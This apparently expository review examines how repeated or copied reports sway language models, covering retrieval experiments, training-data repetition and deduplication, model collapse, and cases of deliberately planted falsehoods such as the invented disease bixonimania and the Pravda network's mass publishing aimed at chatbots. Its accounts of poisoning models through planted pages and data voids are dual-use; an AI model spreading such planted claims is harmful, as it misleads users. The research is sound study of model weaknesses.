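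A longer prompt might confuse a small model. To test this, the researchers placed the three copies among seven reports about other claims, which made the prompt as long as the one with ten copies. phi4 still accepted the claim 93% of the time, so length doesn't explain its drop in acceptance. Length may well explain the drop for Llama 3.2, which accepted only 40%. Some of phi4's answers to the longer lists exceeded the word limit and counted as rejections, but excluding them only raises its acceptance rate for ten copies from 50% to 61%.

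That leaves phi4's behaviour without a tested explanation. Perhaps ten word-for-word identical reports look like spam. The behaviour is weak protection, because ten copies still convinced both models much more often than one report did, and a real search for a widely reprinted story may well return three or four copies instead of ten.

The other odd result is the zero in the table's last column. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had used the note correctly, it would have treated three reprints like one report and accepted about 64% of the claims, but it accepted none. It also accepted none of the true claims about invented people when they carried the same label.

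The forced choice may account for some of this. When the model could answer "unsure", it did so for every labelled claim, which is a reasonable answer to one unverified report. But when it was given a single unlabelled report without that option, it usually answered "true". The label made the model less likely to accept the report than if there had been no copies, so it seems to have treated the label as a warning about the story. An agent with this habit would be hard to mislead with reprints, but it would also reject true stories that many papers took from one agency and properly credited.

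#### When the model already has an opinion

Invented people are an extreme case, because the model has no prior knowledge to weigh against the reports. The researchers also tested false claims that contradicted facts the models could have learned in training. Three copies raised acceptance of these claims from 7% to 24% in phi4, from 6% to 31% in Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 6% to 16% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Prior knowledge considerably reduced acceptance of false claims, but it also reduced acceptance of true ones. When a claim correctly updated an old fact, three copies raised acceptance only to 20%, 39% and 11% in the same three models, respectively.

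The danger is therefore greatest for obscure people, new products and new events, such as a kettle recall from last month, because a model has little to compare the reports with. The percentages won't carry over to real searches, since each report was very short and lacked the context and hedges of a real article.

### Repetition against a more credible source

In those experiments, all the reports agreed. Schuster and colleagues tested whether, when two sources disagree, repetition can make a model choose the answer from the source it would otherwise favor less. They gave 13 models with publicly available weights, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, two tables about a fictional person, building or event. The tables differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and each named a fictional source. They measured how the sources changed the probability of each answer,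 averaged over 7,440 such conflicts.

With one table on each side, the models tended to favour government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. The researchers then set a government agency against social media users in three ways:

- **Two users, two tables.** Two different users each posted the same table. This moved the answers by an average of 33.9 percentage points, and every model now preferred the users' version.
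- **One user, two tables.** The same user's table appeared twice. The average shift was 30.0 points, and the preference again reversed in every model.
- **Two users, one table.** A single table carried both users' names. The shift was only 6.2 points, and the models kept their preference for the government agency.

A second copy of the text swayed the models about five times as much as a second name did. This is closer to the illusory truth effect than to a miscount of sources, because a model that counted sources would have been swayed by two names on one table but not by one person's post appearing twice.

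That is hard to reconcile with the result for Llama 3.2 in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, where three copies from one outlet persuaded the model of nothing and reports from three outlets persuaded it of most claims. The same 3-billion-parameter model was among the 13 that Schuster tested, but on a different task. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, it judged whether a single claim was true. In Schuster's study, it chose between two conflicting answers, and the researchers measured its probabilities instead of using its written reply. A model probably has no fixed rule for counting reports, since even the kind of evidence it responds to can change with the question.

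Schuster and colleagues also told the models to assess each source's credibility and added, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This reduced the effect of repetition but usually didn't fully restore the original ranking of sources. Additional training worked better. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. Together with a prompt about credibility, this cut the effect by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the model's original preferences between sources. The researchers don't know whether the training would help with ordinary web pages, where copies are harder to recognise than two identical tables.

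### Missing, ignoring or misjudging a shared origin

A model that gives copied reports too much weight may do so for any of three reasons. It may fail to detect that the reports share an origin. It may detect this but not use it when weighing the evidence. Or it may adjust for the shared origin by the wrong amount. An experiment that records only the final answer can't distinguish between these failures.

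#### Several papers from one medical trial

Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, used medical papers to separate whether models know that sources share an origin from whether they use that knowledge. A single clinical trial often produces several papers, such as a main report followed by an analysis of one group of patients. These papers differ in wording, and sometimes in authors and findings, but they use data from the same patients.

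One test used papers on erenumab, a migraine drug. The researchers gave GPT-5.5 the main report of a trial called STRIVE and asked which of two other papers came from an independent study, a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of a different trial, ARISE. It correctly chose ARISE all ten times. But in separate calls, the researchers gave it the main report and the later STRIVE analysis and asked it to assess the combined evidence for the drug, and it marked the later analysis as independent corroboration all five times.

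The same thing happened with an asthma drug and a kidney treatment, for a total of 15 errors in 15 calls. Across nine clinical topics, GPT-5.5 correctly handled all 45 control calls, which added either an exact repeat or nothing. It made the error only when the second paper looked different from the first.

Smaller models did worse in different ways. Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B missed the shared origin and chose the right paper in only half of the calls, and their answers depended on which paper came first. Qwen3-4B always identified the shared origin, but did not account for it in the two topics where the model gave usable assessments. Ministral 3 8B did the same in one topic.

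The two questions came in separate calls, so GPT-5.5 was not prompted to use what it could work out when asked. An instruction to group papers by trial provided that prompt. On two further topics, GPT-5.5 wrongly credited the second paper in four calls out of five without the instruction. With the instruction and identifiers showing each paper's trial, it made no such errors and still credited a separate trial. The instruction had no effect on Qwen3-4B or Gemma 3 4B, which still made the error every time.

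These results cover a handful of topics, and repeating a call shows only that the model is consistent. The results also measure labels rather than confidence, so GPT-5.5 may have called a paper "independent corroboration" without becoming much surer that the drug works. A second paper from the same trial can also add useful detail. Still, a reader who saw that label in a medical summary would think that two trials had found the benefit when only one had.

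#### A second speaker or a second observation

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, report better results for some larger models. They wrote 500 fictional scenarios in which sources disagree, for example about where an object is, and asked 13 models which version to choose, telling them which original record each message came from. They then added support in three steps, first repeating a message, then having another speaker pass on the same record, and finally giving that speaker a separate record.

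The table shows how much each step changed the choices of five of the models, in percentage points, in the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios.

| Model | Repeating the message | Another speaker, same record | Separate record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4.3 | 14.0 | 26.0 |

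GPT-5.4 came close to following the Bayesian argument. It hardly responded to repetition or an extra speaker, but responded strongly to a new observation. Claude Opus 4.7 followed the argument less closely, since repetition and an extra speaker together changed its choices by 27 points, as much as a separate record did. Repetition moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 23 points in the opposite direction from a separate record, which resembles phi4's skeptical response to ten identical copies. These scenarios have no correct answer, so the figures show which information affected the models' choices, but not whether it affected them by the right amount.

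Models that could identify where messages came from did not always use that information. GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B correctly answered every question about the messages' origins. But in another set of scenarios, which also varied the sources' past accuracy and the quality of the evidence, whether reports shared a record had almost no effect on either model's choices. The effect was 0.7 points for GPT-6 Sol and 0.4 for Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 70.2 for GPT-5.4. GPT-6 Sol's choices in those scenarios depended almost entirely on the sources' past accuracy, which had an effect of 94.3 points. GPT-6 Sol evidently can use a shared origin, as the table shows, but other information can outweigh it.

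Tests of past accuracy show more clearly that a model can identify the better source without using that information. When one source had been right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in only four, Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5% of the time, but swapping the two records never changed which source's claim it accepted. The same swap changed GPT-6 Sol's choice every time.

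Such habits depend partly on how the prompt presents the facts. When Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts at the end of the prompt for Qwen3.5-27B, the effect of swapping the sources' records rose from 1 to 25.6 points. The effect reached 64.4 points when they also organised the facts by source and added a rule for weighing evidence.

The gap between what a model can establish and what it uses also appears in questions that aren't about sources. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, tested twelve models in more than ten million trials. They asked models to check a proposed answer, and separately offered the same answer as outside evidence while the models were solving the problem. In one set of logic problems, models adopted between 93% and 100% of the wrong answers they had correctly rejected when asked to check them. This makes it less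 surprising that models also fail to use their own finding that two papers describe one trial.

The same experiments offer some evidence that models don't simply count messages. When messages arrived one after another, their combined effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects. A model that gives repetition too much weight may therefore still give later copies less weight than the first.

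#### Too much weight and too little

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, phi4 ignored an explicit note that its reports were one source and treated them as before. Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly used the note but misjudged the shared origin, going from giving the reports some weight to giving them none.

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* describes an experiment that measures such errors exactly. The prompt states how reliable each report is and how strongly reports from the same source depend on one another, so the models don't have to infer the dependence, and a program can calculate the correct probability. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports from one source too much weight at every level of dependence. GPT-6 Luna gave reports too little weight when they were independent.

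*Copies or Sources?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) also compares models with a Bayesian calculation. It studies a model that combines other agents' reports, some of which restate earlier reports. According to *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, telling the model about the reports' sources can make it respond less to documents that are distinct. The response fell by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds. For a claim with otherwise even odds, that is only one to three percentage points, a much milder effect than Gemini 2.5 Pro's reaction. But the error is in the same direction, because information meant to stop a model from counting copies as separate evidence can also make it discount real evidence.

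#### Older and newer models

Many of these models are no longer the strongest available. Llama 3.2 and phi4, which gave the most dramatic results, were small even when new, and developers have since replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 with better models. The 13 models Schuster and colleagues tested are older still, and had to answer without reasoning step by step. These results are good evidence that language models can mistake copies for confirmations, but poor evidence of how often the best current agents do.

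Newer models don't necessarily do better. Zhang and colleagues tested three generations of Qwen models of the same size and found that the newer ones responded less to independent evidence. A separate record changed the choices of Qwen3.5-27B by 58.7 points, Qwen3.6-27B by 26.0 and Qwen3.8-27B by 20.0. However, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted related reports almost perfectly when the prompt stated exactly how the reports were related.

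Web pages rarely state this. To weigh the kettle pages correctly, an agent would have to notice that they all lead back to one blog post. None of these experiments asked a leading model to work that out from ordinary pages.

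## How repetition in training data shapes what a model states

An agent that finds the five kettle pages by search can at least see five web addresses. A model that met the same pages in training can't go back and look at them. During training, developers repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) more accurately. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, give the quantity that this process reduces, called the loss:

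L = −Σ log P(token | preceding tokens)

The training loss is a sum over every token of every document. A sentence that appears on a hundred pages is therefore counted a hundred times, and training on each copy makes the model more likely to repeat it. The loss does not include who wrote a page or where the writer got the information.

Suppose ten pages complete the same sentence about the K2's seal. Nine say that it leaches lead, and one says that it passed a laboratory test. If the model gives "leaches lead" a probability of p, the ten pages add −9 log p − log(1 − p) to the loss. This sum is lowest when p is 0.9, so the model minimizes its loss on these pages by saying "leaches lead" nine times out of ten, even if all nine pages copied the same blogger.

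The model could do better if the surrounding text showed what kind of page it came from. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy in language models, argues that the clues are mostly stylistic, because developers mix text from all kinds of sources without labelling it. Style can help distinguish a laboratory report from a blog post, but it gives little indication of whether a page is a copy.

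### How often a claim has to appear

It is hard to count how often a real fact occurs in a large training set, so Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, invented 2,048 facts about things such as a company that sells silver-plated bicycles. They paraphrased each fact in many documents and mixed a controlled number of those documents into the training data. Models that had not seen a fact answered questions about it at roughly chance level. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so early exposures added more than later ones.

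Repeating a claim in one language had little effect on a model's answers in another. In a small English–Arabic model, an exposure in the other language had only 0.9% of the effect of an exposure in the language of the question. The figure was 5.9% for a model with 7 billion parameters. If much larger models behave similarly, a rumour that spreads only in Arabic will have little effect on answers in English.

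*KoAGE* (2026) found a similar pattern for new Korean words in five models from 2025 and 2026. Accuracy rose by 5.5 percentage points each time a word's mentions in a text collection grew by a fixed factor (one log-unit), and by 3.5 points for each year the word had been in use. The collection is only a stand-in for the models' actual training data, and the result is a correlation.

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes an experiment that further trained models on made-up biographies. One link between a person and an institution rose from 5% to 70% of the sentences, while a competing link stayed at 5%. The models' preference moved towards the more common link in all nine combinations of model and random seed.

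Retrieval may not correct what a model has learned from repetition. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) discusses experiments in which a prompt gives a false capital for a country. The more often the country appeared in training, the more likely models were to ignore the prompt and give the capital they had memorised. An old and widely copied error could therefore survive even when an agent retrieves a correct page. The strength of this effect varies between models and can change considerably with the phrasing of the question.

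### What deduplication removes

Developers usually remove duplicates before training. According to *Merlin* (2026), Katherine Lee and colleagues found in 2022 that removing exact duplicates cut verbatim memorisation about tenfold. They also found that exact duplicates made up 6.7% of C4, a general web collection, and 18.6% of RealNews, a news collection.

*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) points out that exact matching misses a reprint if it has a curly quotation mark or a line break in a different place. Developers therefore look for near-copies too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that removes exact copies, finds likely near-copies with a method called MinHash, and then counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate each pair. If the two documents are similar enough, the pipeline deletes the lower-ranked one.

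MinHash estimates what share of their short word sequences two documents have in common. The developers of *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual training set, use five-word sequences and compute 14 groups of eight numbers for each document. Two documents are candidates for deduplication if all eight numbers match in at least one group. If they share a fraction s of their combined sequences, the probability of this is:

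1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The edited news reprints in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* typically shared 81% of their sequences with the original. MinHash with FineWeb2's settings would catch such a reprint about 94% of the time. Rewrites by language models typically shared only 4% to 6%, and at 6% the chance of detection is about two in a billion.

Software can also compare documents by meaning. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), which presents a model for manufacturing texts, combined this method with MinHash and removed about 80% of its documents. But *Copies Are Not Confirmations* found that such tools rate independent reports of an event nearly as similar to the original report as rewrites of that report, so a strict filter would delete real confirmations along with the copies.

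Even after deduplication, some documents can count more than others. For the language model *K2-V2* (2025), developers removed about 17% of documents as exact duplicates, then removed near-duplicates, partly so that they could choose which documents to repeat. FineWeb2's developers repeat documents according to a rule that takes earlier duplication into account, so a widely copied page can regain some of its extra weight.

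### Why rewordings matter more

Deduplication can miss paraphrased copies, and these may also be the copies a model learns most from. Lee, Huang and colleagues cite an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) in which adding paraphrases raised a model's recall of biographical facts from 9.7% to 96.6%.

In their own experiments, Lee, Huang and colleagues trained models on 36 recent research papers, court opinions and medical case reports. They repeated the original documents, added paraphrases, or retold the content as blog posts, textbook chapters and questions with answers, while keeping the total amount of text the same. In a test that resumed the original training of OLMo-2 7B, they measured how often the model correctly answered multiple-choice questions about facts in the documents:

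| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None of the documents | 34.3% |
| Originals repeated | 37.2% |
| Originals and nine paraphrases of each | 37.5% |
| Retellings only | 42.3% |

Retellings raised accuracy more than twice as much as repetition did, even though the questions used wording close to the originals. The advantage of retellings grew with model size, and a model with 1 billion parameters gained little from them.

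*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that models trained repeatedly on one sentence stating a fact often gave only approximately correct answers to questions that required them to use the fact. Their scores were 26 to 28 percentage points lower under strict marking than under lenient marking. After training on varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points.

These experiments weren't about rumours, but the training loss is calculated the same way for true and false sentences. The kettle story appears online as a blog post, a news item and an entry in a shopping guide, and that kind of variety helped the models in the experiments learn.

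### When true and false claims compete

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, tested whether repetition can displace a fact a model already knows. They continued training four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on statements about 52 well-established facts. The statements imitated social media posts, encyclopedia entries, news, forum posts and academic papers. Some of the statements gave a plausible wrong answer, for example that hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck.

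| Share of statements that were false | Share of false answers after training |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, reaching about 64% in the largest model |

When true and false statements were equally common, the models still gave false answers only a minority of the time, so their earlier training evidently still influenced them. A model would keep its preference for a long stretch of training and then switch quickly. When all the statements were false, the shift became visible after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. Surprisingly, the models' answers shifted more on common facts about concrete things than on specialised facts.

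These amounts are hard to compare with anything on the web, because the training text contained only statements about these facts, whereas ordinary training data would mix them with billions of other sentences. The damage also extended beyond the chosen facts. Scores on a test of commonsense reasoning fell sharply in every condition with false statements, but only modestly when the researchers trained on true ones.

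Copied mistakes also have more influence than independent ones because they all contain the same error. Suppose five of ten pages about the K2 are wrong. If each wrong page names a different fault, a model that reproduces these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each error 10%. If the wrong pages are copies, their shared error also gets 50%.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training favours the truth when correct and wrong answers are equally common. He trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, the correct solutions received 59.0% of the probability in a model with 86 million parameters, compared with the 50% expected from frequency alone. When one false rule produced all the errors, the correct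 solutions received 48.8%, and the small shortfall came from differences in length. Training therefore gave some protection against random errors but generally none against consistent ones, although one kind of consistent error did lose slightly to the truth. These results come from false rules in mathematics, which are not quite the same as copied rumours.

Correcting a model's answer may not undo the effects of a false claim. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on false documents and then had them play a game in which factual answers determined their choice of card. Further training on truthful documents restored the correct facts but not the decisions that depended on them. In another experiment, they used misleading Facebook posts about arson arrests during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Even after the models stopped giving the inflated number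 of arrests, they kept asserting that people had been arrested for arson.

### Putting source labels into training

Developers could restore some of the lost provenance by labeling the training text. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, attached random strings to documents to mark which ones were useful. In later training, their models made more use of new text that carried the "useful" tag.

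Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, trained models on news articles with real labels in front giving the web address, country and continent. They then asked questions whose answers differ by country, such as which agency publishes the census. When the prompt included the same information, 1-billion-parameter models trained on labels adjusted correctly on 7.8% of question pairs, compared with 6.0% for those trained without them. At 3 billion parameters, the share rose from 21.4% to 24.1%.

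These gains are small and concern places rather than reliability. A web address would also identify only the gadget site that ran the kettle story, not the blog the site took it from.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

Scanning electron microscopy is a standard laboratory technique, but "vegetative electron microscopy" doesn't exist. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, trace the phrase to two unrelated accidents. Software that digitised two papers from the 1950s read straight across the columns and joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. The phrase also appeared in Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, apparently because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

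By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* recounts how a Russian chemist noticed it in 2022 in a paper on ibuprofen in wastewater. The paper's publisher retracted it two years later over several concerns, including compromised peer review. When asked about a different paper, the publisher Elsevier said the phrase was short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although that paper had used it for cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier eventually issued a correction.

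Snoswell and colleagues gave language models snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, but the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers compared what developers had disclosed about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl, a vast collection of web pages, as the most likely source.

The test is good evidence that the models had learned the phrase, but not that they put it into the later papers. The papers from 2017 and 2019 are older than GPT-3. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who flagged several of the papers, suspects that an AI model picked up the phrase from a bad scan, and that a network of fraudulent authors then plagiarised the machine-written text. If so, the model caused only part of the spread, and ordinary copying caused the rest. How often the phrase occurred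 in the training data is also unclear, so the case can't be used to estimate how much repetition a model needs.

Removing the phrase from future training data is hard because a keyword filter would also delete the articles that explain the mistake. Snoswell and colleagues note that this would include their own article.

### Model collapse

If AI-written papers enter the next training set, they create a slow feedback loop between models. The best-known research on this loop concerns model collapse. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed that models lose variety when each generation trains on the output of the one before. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that each model produces rare material a little less often, which leaves the next model fewer examples of it to learn from.

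Suppose one document in a thousand mentions an obscure fact, and a model reproduces that frequency perfectly. If the model writes a thousand documents to train its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact, which leaves the successor no way to learn it.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes what eventually happens when models are repeatedly trained on model output with no human text added. In a simple mathematical model, one outcome ends up with all the probability, and each outcome's chance of being that one equals its initial share. A false claim that starts with 10% therefore has a 10% chance of becoming the only answer and a 90% chance of disappearing. Restricting a model to its most likely words raises popular claims' chances above their initial share, because it keeps rare statements out of the next training set.

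Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the outcome is different if developers keep the old data and add the new. For example, suppose a model only estimates an average, each round of training brings the same amount of new data, and only the first round's data are human. If each round's data replace the last, the sampling errors add up, and after ten rounds the error variance is ten times that of the first model. If the data accumulate, the new error in round n has a weight of only 1/n, so the variance is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … times that of the first model. This multiple is 1.55 after ten rounds and always stays below 1.65.

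Whether accumulation avoids collapse depends partly on how collapse is defined. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) compares a model's error with the error it would have had if trained on the same amount of natural data. In the example, ten rounds of human data would have cut the variance to a tenth of the first model's. Accumulation therefore prevents runaway errors but still leaves about fifteen times as much variance as human data would.

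By 2026, the dispute was mainly about how much human data is enough. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that even accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) finds that more human data is required than earlier work implied, and reports evidence that adding a small fixed share each round isn't enough. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that the output of diffusion models, which are often used to generate images, stayed stable when 90% of each round's data was fresh.

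Human data remedies lost variety, but it doesn't correct false claims that people wrote. A developer who carefully preserves human text will also preserve the kettle blogger's post. Xie and Hu list the usual warning signs as less varied wording and worse performance on rare subjects. Those signs would be missing here, because a model can repeat one false claim about the K2 and still write varied, accurate text about everything else.

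Model collapse could still make such a claim harder to correct. If a single laboratory tests the seal and finds no lead, its report is a rare document, and a collapsing model would probably lose the correction long before it lost the widely copied error.

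## Whether a false claim needs many copies or only a lack of rivals

Repetition in training makes a model more likely to state a claim, but an agent that searches the web may repeat a claim from a single page if nothing else it finds answers the question. People who study planted falsehoods therefore disagree about why agents repeat them. One explanation is that false pages outnumber accurate ones in the training data or the search results. The other is that the topic is a *data void*, meaning people have published so little about it that one page can dominate the search results.

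Suppose a search can find f false pages and t accurate ones, and the agent opens one at random. The chance that it opens a false page is f/(f + t):

| Accurate pages | False pages | Chance of opening a false page |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 200 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 200 | 200 | 50% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 83% |

If an agent reads one page on a subject, picked at random, and no accurate pages exist, a single false page is certain to be the one it reads. Publishing another 999 false pages makes no difference. A propagandist competing with 200 accurate pages would need 200 false ones for an even chance that the agent reads a false page. Real search engines rank pages rather than picking at random, so these figures only illustrate the logic.

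If agents repeat a false claim because many pages make it, a large enough campaign should work even for well-covered events, and a lone page on an obscure subject should have little effect. If the cause is a data void, the lone page should be enough, and agents should resist a campaign about a well-covered event however large it is. Both explanations predict errors when many false pages cover an obscure subject, so errors there don't favour either one. Removing copies would help if volume is the cause, while a data void requires somebody to publish an accurate page.

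### An invented disease and a hot-dog contest

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye disease called bixonimania to see whether language models would filter it out. The symptoms were sore eyes and discoloured eyelids, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. Her team put out two blog posts and two preprints (papers that no journal has reviewed) in early 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and at least one of the preprints stated that it was entirely made up.

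Nature reported the results in April 2026. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania an "intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, which can lead a model to treat it as real, but others were to questions about eyelid colour and blue light that didn't mention it.

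This took little material. *Bixonimania* (2024), one of the two papers, credited to Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, appeared on the preprint server on 6 May 2024, so it can't have influenced answers that chatbots gave in April. That leaves the blog posts and perhaps the other preprint as possible sources.

In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that she ran no mass campaign and thought there were too few mentions for the disease's name to show up. She attributes the result mainly to training data, particularly Common Crawl. The timing suggests retrieval is the more likely cause, because new pages usually take longer than a few months to reach users through training.

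In her account, when she described pink eyelids, the chatbot also began with conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested the invented disease, bixonimania, only after she had ruled out other causes and mentioned long hours at a screen. The same few pages had much less influence when real diseases could also answer the question, as the data-void explanation predicts.

A peer-reviewed paper in the journal Cureus later cited one of the fake preprints as evidence of an emerging condition, according to the newsletter aicentral. Osmanovic Thunström believes this citation made the models more likely to treat the disease as real. That is plausible, but she does not compare their answers before and after the citation.

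Cureus retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, and the server withdrew the preprint on 10 April. ChatGPT might still have suggested bixonimania to a user in 2025, according to Smithsonian magazine. The fake papers' jokes and lack of review had not prevented the errors, but publicity has ended the data void. Bixonimania now has a Wikipedia page, and an agent that searches for it should find many pages about the hoax.

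Thomas Germain's hot-dog article, which ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they can eat, is a simpler case because it was a single page on a personal site. Germain reported for the BBC in February 2026 that ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating his invented ranking within a day, while Anthropic's Claude was not fooled. Presumably nobody else had ever published such a ranking, so the page had no rivals. Claude's answer shows that a data void doesn't force an agent to repeat the only page it finds.

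These two cases show that a falsehood doesn't always need many copies. They fit the controlled tests in which some models treated a single report about an invented person as true. But neither experimenter compared one page with twenty, so extra copies might still have made the chatbots repeat the claims more often or more confidently.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 Moscow-based websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, drew wide attention to it in March 2025. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), Sadeghi and Blachez reported that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to influence chatbots more than human readers.

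NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33.55% of their answers, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no real answer in 18.22%, according to the news digest infoDOCKET (2025). The digest also quotes the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that calls the tactic "LLM grooming", meaning publishing material in bulk so that language models will absorb it. The group gave the volume explanation, arguing that a larger set of pro-Russian stories is more likely to end up in a model.

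Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues challenged this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2025). They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation.

In their own test, on 22 April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned broad claims that reputable outlets had widely debunked, and five closely followed details that appeared only in Pravda stories. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which produced 416 answers.

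Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) referred to a Pravda site. Fourteen of these references came in response to NewsGuard's questions and 20 in response to the very specific questions about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. None came in response to questions about the three widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that chatbots turn to the network when they can't find anything better.

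#### How far the evidence goes

The references fit the data-void explanation well, but most of the false answers had no visible connection to the Pravda network. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Almost all the references came from Copilot, whereas Gemini supported the false claim in 13.5% of its answers in each city, which works out to 14 of the 21 false answers. The study's best evidence for data voids therefore doesn't explain most of the false answers.

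An absence of links doesn't rule out grooming either, because a model that absorbed a claim in training could repeat it without citing any page. The study is also smaller than it looks, because all 416 answers respond to the same 13 questions.

Even so, the result makes it unlikely that the network had broadly overwhelmed these chatbots. If its 3.6 million articles had outweighed everything else, the three broad claims should have produced references to Pravda domains too. The appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, also lists no references for one of NewsGuard's own questions, whether President Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's social network Truth Social. When asked the same question that November, ChatGPT and Copilot called the claim false and linked to fact-checks, according to a commentary from an Australian university,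 UTS (2025).

NewsGuard's own staff accept that data voids matter. Sadeghi acknowledged in *AI and Data Voids* (2025), months before the Harvard study appeared, that chatbots do well on events with extensive coverage. When NewsGuard asked about the massacre of civilians in Bucha, Ukraine, every chatbot except China's DeepSeek correctly attributed it to Russia. In the headline of his article *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Crovitz, blames the shortage of other sources.

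Sadeghi nevertheless considers saturation the underlying problem. In a NewsGuard audit in May 2025, some chatbots no longer cited Pravda sites but still repeated Russian falsehoods, citing other propaganda sites instead. Now at the security company Alethea, she still describes grooming as publishing unreliable content at scale.

The May audit suggests a smaller role for the number of copies. In a data void, if an AI company blocks one site, a copy elsewhere can replace it. The publisher can therefore benefit from the copies even if the agent doesn't treat their number as evidence.

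A propagandist can also create a data void by inventing something. In January 2025, Russian state media claimed that a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen had died in a Russian strike on Kryvyi Rih, Ukraine. The Danish military denied having any such instructor. Until then, Sadeghi writes, the name had been associated only with an obscure 19th-century immigrant to the United States. Several chatbots repeated the story as fact. Although the war was one of the most heavily reported subjects in the world, there was little coverage of the instructor because he had just been invented.

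This partly reconciles the two sides. A network that publishes millions of articles can publish a little about a great many subjects, and some of those subjects will have no rival pages, so the network doesn't have to outnumber the accurate pages on any subject. We can't tell from the total of 3.6 million how many pages carried each of NewsGuard's 15 stories, so the total doesn't establish that any of them succeeded because it had many copies.

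#### Languages with less competition

Comparisons between languages are another test, because the amount of accurate reporting that competes with the same propaganda varies by language. Sadeghi describes tests by the Times of London and a Nordic research centre in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. In NewsGuard's own tests, chatbots failed 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English.

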